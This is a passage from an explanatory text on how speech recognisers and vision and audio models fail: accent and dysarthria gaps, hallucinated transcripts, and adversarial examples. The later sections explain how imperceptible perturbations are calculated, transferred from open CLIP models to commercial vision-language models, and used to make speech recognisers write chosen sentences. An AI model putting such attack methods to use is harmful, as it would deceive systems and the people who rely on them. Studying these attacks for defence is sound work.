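Other tests support the distinction. Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to Robots*, ran four recognisers on recordings of speakers of many native languages reading the same English paragraph. Error rates were only 3 to 6 percent, but rose to between 7 and 10 percent for Nigerian speakers reading sentences full of names of people and places. WildASR's accented English was also easy to recognise, but its speakers include Canadians and Australians, whose English is not rare in training data.

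If a recogniser misses a familiar word in an unfamiliar pronunciation, its concept of that word covers fewer cases than the concept of a listener who understands it. A surname absent from its training data is a different problem, because the recogniser has no concept of that name to apply. Many listeners from other continents would also misspell the name, so a 70 percent error rate on names does not by itself show a gap between machines and people.

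Evaluators have started to include more accents. The Open ASR Leaderboard now has private recordings in five accents, and it added Egyptian and Nigerian English in November 2026 (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). Accents outside these collections still cause errors. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), all the open models did substantially worse on Nepali speakers than on audiobooks, although the two sets of recordings differ in material as well as accent.

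### Speech that strangers cannot understand

Speech recognisers are harder to compare with people when human listeners differ widely from one another. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser built for one Czech teenager with a spinal injury. The teenager has severe dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles used for speech, and breathes through an opening in the windpipe. The unmodified Whisper Large V3 recognised none of the teenager's words correctly.

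The researchers played 25 recordings of one to three words each, in random order, to eight Czech speakers who did not know the teenager and to four of the teenager's assistants. The average character error rate was 118 percent for the strangers and 71 percent for the assistants. The trained recogniser had an error rate of 56.5 percent, lower than three of the four assistants. The fourth assistant's rate was clearly lower still, at 42.3 percent. That assistant was one of the researchers, had prepared the recordings, knew what the teenager was likely to say and was used to hearing the voice without seeing the face.

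On the same 25 recordings, the recogniser does far better than people or clearly worse, depending on who listens. If strangers set the human standard, none of the recogniser's errors count against it. The best listener's result shows that the recordings contained more usable information than the recogniser extracted, at least for someone with the right expectations. People can understand even more in daily life, where the teenager's family and experienced carers follow the conversation, watch the lips and ask again when they are unsure. The experiment allowed none of this.

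Most of the recogniser's improvement came from recordings of the teenager's own voice. The researchers started from a small version of Whisper. Training it further on ordinary Czech did not lower the average error rate, even when they distorted the Czech to resemble the teenager's speech. Adding 21.5 hours of the teenager's speech lowered the rate to 66 percent, and about 6 more hours, recorded with the phone used for the finished system, lowered it to 51 percent. The ordinary Czech did help when combined with the teenager's speech. On spontaneous conversation, a version trained without it had an error rate of 95 percent, compared with 64 percent for the version trained on both.

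About a fifth of the remaining errors in conversation occurred because the system cut the recording in the wrong places, often after mistaking the other person's voice for the teenager's. The teenager said the recogniser understood most things but had trouble with the names of rockets and space shuttles, and that most people do too.

Recognition is more accurate for less severe impairments and for English, which has more data. Nadrchal and colleagues report that Whisper Large V3 has a word error rate of 23.6 percent on recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, a large collection of impaired English speech. The winning team in the project's 2025 competition reached 8 percent by further training a different recogniser.

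### Which gaps more recordings close

Recognition of children's speech has improved similarly. *Speech Recognition for Early Learning*, from the company DrivenData, describes what it calls the largest dataset of transcribed English child speech for building open recognisers. A model trained on it makes about half as many errors as the leading open alternatives. Its word error rate is 5 percent for children aged 12 and over and 11 percent at ages 5 to 7, but still 31 percent at ages 3 and 4.

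The same probably applies to regional Mandarin. WildASR's Chinese accents come from the public KeSpeech collection, on which six of the seven systems had error rates between 38 and 63 percent. The seventh, Qwen2-Audio, had an error rate of 7.5 percent, which Tay and colleagues attribute to broader coverage in its Chinese training data. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.77 percent on KeSpeech for a newer system. This is the developers' own figure, and the system may have been trained on other recordings from the same collection. Even so, the result shows that a recogniser can learn these pronunciations, so the other systems' failures reflect gaps in what they had learned rather than sounds too ambiguous to recognise.

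However, a good score on one collection of recordings may not extend to the whole dialect. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports a word error rate of 25.6 percent for Swiss German, while earlier publications reported rates between 12.1 and 17.5 percent. One of the earlier systems had used test material in training. Another was tested on radio broadcasts from the same collection as its training data, with the same recording conditions and the same conventions for writing the dialect down. Both practices can make a recogniser look more accurate than it would be on everyday conversation.

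Additional training can make a recogniser worse on material unlike its training data. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) compares a recogniser fine-tuned on 997 hours of Turkish with the unmodified Whisper Large V3. The fine-tuned recogniser did better on every test set that resembled its training data, by up to 2.9 percentage points. The two performed equally well on private recordings of medical speech, but the fine-tuned one was 1.5 points worse on private noisy recordings. It still ranked first on the Turkish leaderboard, with an average error rate across five test sets of 9.71 percent against 9.90.

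## Why do audio systems report words and sounds that were not there?

Speech recognisers hallucinate, writing words or whole sentences that correspond to nothing in the recording. This differs from mishearing, as when a recogniser in WildASR wrote "shouting" for a child's "searching", which sounds a little like it. The main cause of hallucination is the language prior, which largely determines the output when the audio contains little usable information. Models that describe other sounds, such as animal noises or running water, also name things that are absent, partly for the same reason.

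### How "delete" becomes "delete all"

The probability of the next word combines the fit of the audio with the language prior, the same two factors that older recognisers modelled separately:

p(next word | words so far, audio) ∝ p(audio | next word, words so far) × p(next word | words so far)

When the audio fits several continuations equally well, the prior decides between them.

Suppose a bad connection cuts off a voice command right after "delete". The decoder can end the transcript there or add "all". The recording fits both choices equally well, so their probabilities depend only on the prior. If the prior makes "all" four times as likely as stopping, the probability of "all" is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent. A system that samples words according to their probabilities will write "delete all" four times out of five, and one that always takes the most probable word will write it every time.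 Tay and colleagues use these two commands to illustrate the danger for voice agents, which act on the transcript.

A second of silence after "delete" should make "all" less likely. If such silence is 20 times as likely when the speaker has finished as when the speaker is saying "all", the odds of "all" fall from 4:1 to 4:20, a probability of 17 percent. But the decoder can make this correction only if it has learned to associate silence with an absence of words. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) argues that many recognisers have little chance to learn this. Developers cut their training recordings to the parts that contain speech, so almost no training example has an empty transcript as the correct answer.

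Each invented word also becomes one of the "words so far" and makes continuations that fit it more probable, so one wrong word can lead to an invented sentence or an endlessly repeated phrase.

### Noise gaps and unfinished sentences

Tay and colleagues tested the effect of pauses by inserting three or five bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech. Each burst lasted 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, so this added at most two seconds of noise to a recording and removed none of its words. The table gives the seven recognisers' average error rates, measured by word for English and by character for the other languages.

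| Language | Read speech | Read speech with noise gaps | Conversation | Conversation with noise gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1% | 6.7% | 19.9% | 87.6% |
| Chinese | 7.8% | 13.2% | 14.6% | 24.9% |
| Japanese | 5.1% | 10.0% | 19.7% | 138.7% |
| Korean | 5.9% | 12.8% | 19.5% | 140.5% |

Only added characters can push the error rate above 100 percent, so the Japanese average implies at least 39 of them for every 100 spoken. A few very long outputs could account for much of this, since one system repeating the same text over and over can raise the average of all seven. It is less clear why the same gaps do so little harm when the speech is read aloud from a text. Perhaps this is because the rest of a well-formed sentence is easy to predict, so the prior and the audio agree after each gap, while informal talk could continue in many ways.

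Systems make many errors on very short remarks even without added noise. On English recordings of fewer than six words, which last 1.2 seconds on average, the seven systems had error rates of 39 to 74 percent. These figures are inflated because one wrong word in a two-word remark counts as a 50 percent error rate, but some of the outputs bore no relation to the sound. One system responded to "Yeah" with an apology that it could not listen to audio files, a sentence more likely to come from a chatbot than to appear in a transcript. Tay and colleagues suggest that systems fail on short clips because the clips contain little acoustic evidence and developers often remove them from training data.

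The team also cut recordings off mid-sentence or mid-word. Six of the systems had error rates of 11 to 15 percent on the truncated English recordings, and GPT-4o Transcribe had 38 percent. One system completed the fragment "so Putin took the" with a fluent sentence about Putin taking the measure of the West.

Tay and colleagues computed a "hallucination error rate" to measure errors that change the meaning. In English it was 21 to 39 percent for short remarks and 6 to 12 percent for cut-off speech. For cut-off speech in the other three languages it ranged from 11 to 57 percent. These figures probably overstate how often systems invent things, because they also include small slips that change the meaning, such as "no I can't" for "no I can". The hallucination error rate can also be much lower than the ordinary error rate. On cut-off Japanese, Qwen2-Audio had a character error rate of 224 percent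 but a hallucination error rate of 21.5 percent, which is consistent with a minority of recordings producing very long outputs.

### Whisper's invented sentences

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, had already linked invented text to pauses. In April and May 2023 they used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe 13,140 recordings twice each. The recordings, each about one sentence long, came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that results from brain injury. They then checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed and contained extra words.

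The team found invented text in Whisper's transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript went on to recommend softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second recommended dipping sticks in egg wash. A retelling of Cinderella ended with "Thank you for watching!" The team judged 38 percent of the inventions harmful because they contained, for example, violence, made-up illnesses or false claims of authority. Inventions were more common for people whose recordings had a larger share of time without speech, which is typical of aphasia. The method would have missed any invention that Whisper repeated word for word in both transcripts, so the true rate for these recordings may be higher.

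Whisper hallucinates far more often when nobody speaks. Zolkepli ran the later Whisper Large V3 on 1,810 recordings without speech. It wrote words for 62 percent of the clips of quiet room noise, 97 percent of the music and 90 percent of the other sounds, and it produced at least a full stop for every clip. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier result of 40 percent for the same model. The two tests used different recordings, and Zolkepli had switched off a safeguard in Whisper's software that retries doubtful passages.

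Other recognisers have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer ones, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, wrote text for 25 to 29 percent of files that contained only noise. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark invented text in business-call transcripts produced by seven recognisers, including four versions of Whisper. The annotators found invented text in 21 to 44 percent of the recordings, depending on the system. The team had selected the recordings on which the systems disagreed most, so these rates do not represent everyday use. Invented text appeared even in transcripts with word error rates as low as 6 percent.

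The type of decoder may affect how much text a recogniser invents at a time. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues tested four recognisers on recordings of children with a cleft lip and palate, many of them single words or syllables. Error rates ranged from 170 to 668 percent, mostly because of hallucinations. A Parakeet model had the lowest rate, and the researchers suspect that its transducer decoder limits hallucinations. In tests by Barański and colleagues, a later Parakeet model invented text in 34 percent of the recordings, slightly more than average, but it rarely fell into loops and most of its inventions were minor insertions.

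Much of the invented text consists of a few stock phrases. On average, a recogniser's ten most frequent invented phrases made up 55 percent of everything it invented, and "you", "okay" and "thank you" appeared on every system's list. A strong prior would produce such phrases, because they are common and complete in themselves. But Barański and colleagues also mention unreliable training data as a cause. Whisper learned from web audio, where a caption like "thank you for watching" may well accompany closing music. If so, the system has learned a false link between the music and the words, and the music triggers the phrase rather than just failing to prevent it.

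### What the repairs changed

Some developers put a separate speech detector in front of the recogniser and leave the recogniser unchanged, while others change the network. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that changing selected attention heads reduced hallucinations on recordings without speech by over 80 percent, with no loss of accuracy on speech.

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear classifier could predict Whisper's hallucinations from the numbers inside its encoder. Those numbers therefore contained relevant information that the decoder failed to use, much as with the touching circles in simple drawings. Shifting some of them reduced the hallucination rate of Whisper Large V3 on non-speech audio from 87 to 27 percent, but slightly increased errors on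 real speech.

Making a recogniser less likely to invent words can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data. It wrote words for only 17 percent of the quiet clips. But it recognised 41 percent of the stock phrases when someone spoke them, compared with 70 percent for the original Whisper. It also left out all of the speech in 58 percent of the clips with repeated words. Its specialisation in Malay may explain some of the missed speech.

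Zolkepli's own remedy was to train on both kinds of example. He collected some 41,000 hallucinated phrases in 100 languages and converted them to speech with a synthesiser. He compared 33 pairs of retrained models that differed only in whether their training included these spoken phrases. Adding the phrases reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved recognition of the phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 2.4 percent of the quiet clips and recognised 83 percent of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 48 percent of a harder set of real recordings without a voice. The test phrases were also synthetic speech, like those in training, so the gain for real speakers may be smaller.

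### People fill gaps too

In 1970 the psychologist Richard Warren recorded the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city" and replaced the first "s" in "legislatures" with a cough. *Missing phonemes are perceptually restored but differently by native and non-native listeners* recounts that listeners could not say exactly where the cough occurred and reported that no speech sound was missing. Psychologists call this phonemic restoration.

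When noise hides part of a word, people fill in the sound they expect. *Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing* gives the example of a noise followed by "-ask", which listeners may hear as "mask" or "task" depending on the context and their recent experience. *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex* reports brain recordings in which activity in a language area of the frontal cortex predicted the word a person would later report, and the auditory cortex then responded as if the missing sound had been present. Like audio systems, people therefore combine a prior with the sound, and they can do so without being aware of it.

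One difference is that people treat silence as evidence that a sound was absent. *Phonemic restoration in Alzheimer’s disease and semantic dementia* reports that when Warren replaced the cough with a silent gap, listeners could locate the gap accurately. A cough could have covered an "s", but an "s" would have been audible in a silent gap. In the formula, p(audio | word) is therefore close to zero for silence, and no ordinary prior can make up for that. Whisper's output on quiet recordings suggests that it has not reliably learned to treat silence this way.

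Restoration also adds much less speech. In these experiments, people filled in a sound in a word whose other sounds they had heard, whereas Whisper added whole sentences about cooking.

Noise can even help people understand speech. *Effect of Speech Degradation on Top-Down Repair* describes experiments in which listeners understood interrupted speech better once loud noise filled the silent gaps. These experiments are not equivalent to WildASR, whose result seems opposite, because WildASR put the noise between stretches of intact speech rather than where speech was missing. Tay and colleagues also give no separate human error rate for the noise gaps.

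### Goats, cows and other absent sounds

Audio-language models describe recordings of any kind and answer questions about them. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025) summarises tests from 2024 in which such models captioned recordings accurately but often answered yes when asked whether an absent sound was present. The models were especially likely to falsely report sounds that were very common in their training data.

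If the language prior causes such answers, subtracting it should reduce them. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) scored each possible next word with and without the recording, and favoured words that the recording made more probable. On tests with absent sounds, this raised three models' F1 scores by between 0.05 and 0.43. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false reports and misses.

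Some questions about recordings can be answered from their wording alone. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, cite one that asks for the source of "the moo sound". They gave eight models three standard tests, first with the recordings and then with only the questions.

| Test | With audio | Without audio | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% |
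| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% |

Foo and colleagues found that the models kept 60 to 72 percent of their scores without any audio. Guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right, and counting only what the models scored above that, they kept 29 to 45 percent. How much the recordings help depends heavily on how the questions are worded. On the questions about everyday sounds, the recordings raised accuracy only from 41.6 to 44.5 percent in MMAU-Pro, but from 47.2 to 72.8 percent in MMAU. The models can evidently recognise many sounds, but some tests hardly require them to.

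Too little use of the audio cannot explain every invented sound, because a model may also use the recording and still name the wrong sound. Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *From Attention to Semantics*, examined how much the model Audio Flamingo 3 used the audio when describing 495 recordings. It used the audio about as much for invented sounds as for real ones. For one recording, the model correctly reported flowing water but also reported a bleating goat that was not there. The researchers compared the model's internal representation of the relevant moments with its representations of written captions. The closest captions matched the report for the water but not for the goat. When the researchers silenced the moments linked to the goat, both the goat and the water disappeared from the description.

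### Is a learned word tied to its sound?

Hallucinations show that a recogniser can write a word without its sound, but a correct word might also owe little to the sound. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, tested this by silencing one word, or sometimes a short phrase, in each of almost 9,000 recordings of talks, meetings and audiobooks. For a word that the decoder writes in one piece, their measure is equivalent to

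contribution of the sound = p(word | earlier words, full recording) / p(word | earlier words, recording with the word silenced)

The contribution counted as low if the ratio was 2 or less. Across the six recognisers, 33 to 49 percent of correctly transcribed single words fell into this group. The share had no evident relation to accuracy. Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest average word error rate, 5.2 percent, but the second-highest share of low-contribution words, 44 percent.

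These percentages do not mean that the recognisers ignore the sound of a third or more of the words. No probability can exceed 1, so a word that still has a probability of 0.6 after silencing has a ratio of at most 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. Any word that the rest of the recording makes more likely than not therefore counts as low, even if the system follows its sound closely when it is present. Neighbouring sounds may also contain traces of the missing word. People could probably fill in many of the same words, though they would notice the gap. The study does not compare the recognisers with people.

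Sailor and colleagues then let the systems transcribe the silenced recordings freely. The systems still wrote 76 to 83 percent of the correct words and phrases in the fifth with the lowest contributions, but only about 1 percent of those in the fifth with the highest. The recognisers evidently depend almost completely on the sound when the context leaves several words open, but they often write a word without its sound when the context makes that word likely. A harder test would replace "mask" with a clearly spoken "task" in a sentence that favours "mask". A system that follows the sound should then write "task".

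The sound of a word makes a recogniser much more likely to write it, but the absence of that sound often does little to prevent the word from appearing. As a result, the learned concept of "thank you" includes some recordings of music and empty rooms in which no listener would hear the phrase. Zolkepli's paired models suggest that this is partly a gap in training, since they improved both at recognising the phrases and at leaving them out once they had examples of each.

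## How can a change nobody notices alter what a system sees or hears?

An ordinary image classifier can label 95 percent of the pictures in a test correctly, yet get every one of them wrong after changes too small for most people to notice. On the same test, the best classifier trained to withstand such changes gets about 74 percent of the altered pictures right. Large vision-language models and speech recognisers were still vulnerable in 2026. Random noise of the same strength does much less harm. These changes do more because someone calculates them from the network itself, or from a similar one, so that thousands of tiny differences all push its answer the same way.

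### What counts as an adversarial example

Treat a picture x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. Adding a small change d to the numbers gives a new picture, x + d. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, count d as a successful attack if it meets two conditions:

the class k with the highest p(k | x + d) is not y

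‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖d‖, the norm of d, is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Image researchers mostly use the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single number. Their usual limit for small pictures is 8/255, so each red, green or blue value may rise or fall by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Another common norm, especially for sound, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

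An attack is *targeted* if it must produce one particular wrong answer, such as a chosen sentence, and *untargeted* if any wrong answer will do. The "natural adversarial examples" in ImageNet-A do not fit the definition, because nobody altered those photographs.

The two conditions don't include people's judgments. They rely on ε being too small for anyone to label the altered picture differently, which is false for some pictures.

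### Many tiny changes add up

The simplest explanation of how such changes work comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Consider a classifier that decides between "cat" and "dog" by computing one weighted sum of the n numbers in the picture:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive s means "cat". Changing the picture by d changes s by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ. To lower s as much as the limit permits, an attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight by the full ε and raises every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each term then pushes s down, and the total is

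largest change in s = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × m

where m is the average absolute weight.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each picture is 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. With an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, an attack can move the score s by 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. If s starts at 0.9, the attack can lower the probability of "cat" from 71 to 48 percent, which flips the label to "dog", without changing any number by more than about 3 percent of its range.

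If the attacker instead raised or lowered each number by ε at random, most of the effects would cancel out. For weights of equal size, the typical change in s would be ε × m × √n, or about 0.017. The calculated change therefore moves s √n times as far as a typical random one, or 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 times as far for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels.

Experiments with real networks show the same contrast. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* describes a handwritten-digit test from the first paper about adversarial examples. Calculated changes averaging 0.063 in size, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Larger random noise, averaging 0.1, reduced it only to 51 percent.

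A deep network has no single list of weights connecting pixels to scores, so an attacker who has the network can compute how steeply the loss rises or falls with each pixel and use those slopes instead. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s this way, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of its altered pictures. These changes were as large as a quarter of the brightness range, so people could see them but could still read the digits. For a photograph, changes about as large as the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image changed GoogLeNet's answer.

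The linear sum is only an approximation for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along the line from a picture to its adversarial version than along a random direction. The calculation still shows that an imperceptible change can have a large effect if its parts add up. It does not explain why training leaves networks so sensitive, and researchers still disagree about the reason.

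### Why measured robustness is an upper limit

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can check every change. Even if each number in a CIFAR-10 picture could move only in whole steps from −8 to +8, there would be 17 to the power of 3,072 combinations. Researchers therefore run strong attacks and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. A better attack might succeed on some of those pictures, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, as Salvatore and colleagues point out.

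Early evaluations often greatly overestimated how well defences worked. A large study tested defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and found lower robust accuracy than the original publications had reported for almost every one. *RobustBench* (2020) then introduced a public ranking of classifiers, all tested with AutoAttack.

AutoAttack also misses failures. On the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10, one defence's robust accuracy fell from 71.28 percent under AutoAttack to 64.20 percent when researchers added changes calculated from a related network. Another defence fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent under further attacks.

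For some networks, researchers can also prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. One network on the list has a proven lower bound of 32.24 percent and scores 32.64 percent under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But it labels only 44.73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, far fewer than networks without such a proof.

### Training on the worst case

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, which includes attacks in the training procedure. Instead of lowering the loss L on the original pictures, it looks for weights θ that make the loss small after the worst allowed change to each picture:

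minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

For each batch of pictures, the training program first searches for changes that raise the loss (the "max" step), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures (the "min" step). The search usually takes ten rounds of calculation, so training requires many times more computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on altered pictures, using a one-round search that took little computation to find the alterations. The network's error rate on altered pictures fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent when tested against that same weak attack. Its average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4 percent. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86 to 90 percent, because random changes almost never line up with the network's weights.

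The table shows four networks from the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, published 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leading entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry, published 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 22 percentage points between the 2018 and 2020 entries, but by only 8 in the next four years. The 2024 network still ranked first in an April 2026 copy of the list, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also listed it first in June. The task has only ten classes, which makes it much easier than ordinary recognition. On the RobustBench ranking for similar pictures in 100 classes, the best entry labels 75.22 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and has a robust accuracy of 42.66 percent.

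The table understates how much ordinary accuracy networks lose when they are made robust. It shows a loss of about one percentage point, but its standard network is an old one. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with a modern standard network that labels 99.44 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the robust ones reach 82 to 94 percent. A substantial gap remains when the robust and standard networks have the same design, so adversarial training itself must account for much of the loss.

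### Would more data and computing power be enough?

The researchers behind the 2024 network also estimated how far the method could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For perfectly realistic artificial pictures, it is

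loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains however large they become. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best network had needed a little over 10²¹.

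Such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong, but the team had another reason to expect a limit near 90 percent. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures when AutoAttack altered them. Three team members labelled about 64 percent of those 2,629 altered pictures correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44 percent correctly. If the people would have labelled all the other altered pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 percent.

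Some of the alterations changed what people saw. In one picture, for example, they no longer saw the horse that was in the original. Bartoldson and colleagues called a picture invalid unless at least two of the four observers labelled it correctly or one did so with high confidence. For 39 percent of the 727 invalid pictures, most observers gave the same wrong answer as the network. So changes of up to 8/255 can alter what people see in such tiny pictures, at least when an attacker aims them at a network that is already fairly robust. The invalid pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, since people no longer classify them correctly either.

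Removing the invalid pictures raised the network's score to 79.49 percent and the people's to 96.46 percent. The remaining 17-point gap is better evidence of a difference between the network and people than the gap between 73.71 and 100 percent.

The human figures are rough. The three observers belonged to the research team, and no one tested whether people would label the other 7,371 pictures correctly. People also misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 pictures before any alteration, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The 90 percent measures how well people cope with changes calculated to fool the network. It is weak evidence of how they would do if someone could calculate the worst change for a human observer.

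### Large vision-language models are still vulnerable

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate harmful changes directly. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) does this for several open models by attacking only the encoder, which requires less computation than attacking the whole model. If a small change makes the encoder's vectors resemble those of a different picture, the decoder will tend to describe that picture instead.

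Keeping the weights of the leading commercial models secret gives them only limited protection. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change calculated from one network also fools another. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available CLIP models to calculate changes to pictures, then tried the altered pictures on commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts on two kinds of task, success rates ranged from 22 to 100 percent across six models. When an attack succeeded, the model answered confidently about something the picture did not show. Zhang and colleagues call this a failure of perception, because the attack changes what the model takes the picture to show.

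Slightly newer models have the same weakness. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes a picture of a pizza altered so that a machine would mistake it for a picture of elephants. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all described elephants in their natural surroundings. In another example, the models described a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they show that such errors still occur but not how often.

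People may notice some of these changes. In *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026), some replies from Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 to altered pictures mention an "almost painterly" texture or a dream-like filter. If people see these effects too, the attack is less stealthy, but the system's error is still a failure of recognition if people can tell what the picture shows.

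These success rates cannot be compared directly with the 73.71 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the pictures, tasks and permitted changes all differ. They probably understate the weakness of the commercial models, since an attacker with access to the weights could calculate more effective changes than one working from a substitute model.

### Making a recogniser write a chosen sentence

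Sound gives an attacker even more numbers to alter. At 16,000 samples a second, one second of sound contains more numbers than five CIFAR-10 pictures. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that a small change to a recording could make Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an open neural recogniser, write any sentence they chose. They picked ten wrong transcripts at random for each of 100 recordings, and in every case they made the recogniser write the chosen text exactly.

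They measured the change by comparing its loudest point with the loudest point of the recording:

relative loudness in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(peak of change / peak of recording)

The average change was −31 decibels, so its peak was about 3 percent of the recording's peak. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and someone talking. The changes ranged widely, from −45 decibels (about half a percent) to −15 (about 18 percent). With somewhat larger changes than average, Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as sentences. They could also hide speech by making DeepSpeech output nothing.

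The attack had practical limits. Carlini and Wagner needed full access to the recogniser's weights and about an hour of computing for each altered recording. They also fed the altered file directly to the recogniser instead of playing it through a loudspeaker.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily identify the changes in earlier attacks of this type. They hid their own changes with auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter ones at nearby frequencies inaudible. In a test with listeners, the new changes were effectively imperceptible. The speech recognizer still output the chosen sentence every time. Some versions also worked under simulated room acoustics, a step towards attacks that work through a loudspeaker.

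### Whisper copes with noise better than with attacks

OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of varied recordings, and it handles ordinary noise unusually well. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it also withstands calculated changes. They compared Whisper with a SpeechBrain recogniser trained on far less speech, using 75 audiobook recordings. In the table, the random noise is as loud as the speech, while the calculated change has one hundredth of the speech's amplitude, a difference of 40 decibels.

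| Recogniser | Weights | Unaltered | Random noise as loud as the speech | Calculated change at 1% of the amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

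For every version of Whisper in the table, the faint calculated change did slightly more damage than random noise with a hundred times its amplitude. Whisper small and the SpeechBrain recogniser are similar in size and in accuracy on clean speech. Whisper small had a much lower error rate than SpeechBrain with random noise, but almost the same rate with the calculated change. Training on more varied recordings had therefore prepared it for random noise but hardly at all for noise designed to fool it. The larger versions of Whisper did better under attack, but still got a third of the words wrong, which is too many for a recogniser to be of much use.

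Attacks designed to make Whisper output one particular sentence succeeded on 53 to 100 percent of recordings, depending on the version. These rates are imprecise because the researchers tried only 17 recordings. The largest multilingual versions also required louder changes to the audio.

Most of these changes work only on the recording they were calculated for, but Olivier and Raj found a single faint sound that worked on many recordings in seven languages. It led Whisper medium to misidentify the spoken language, and error rates rose by 20 to 40 percentage points.

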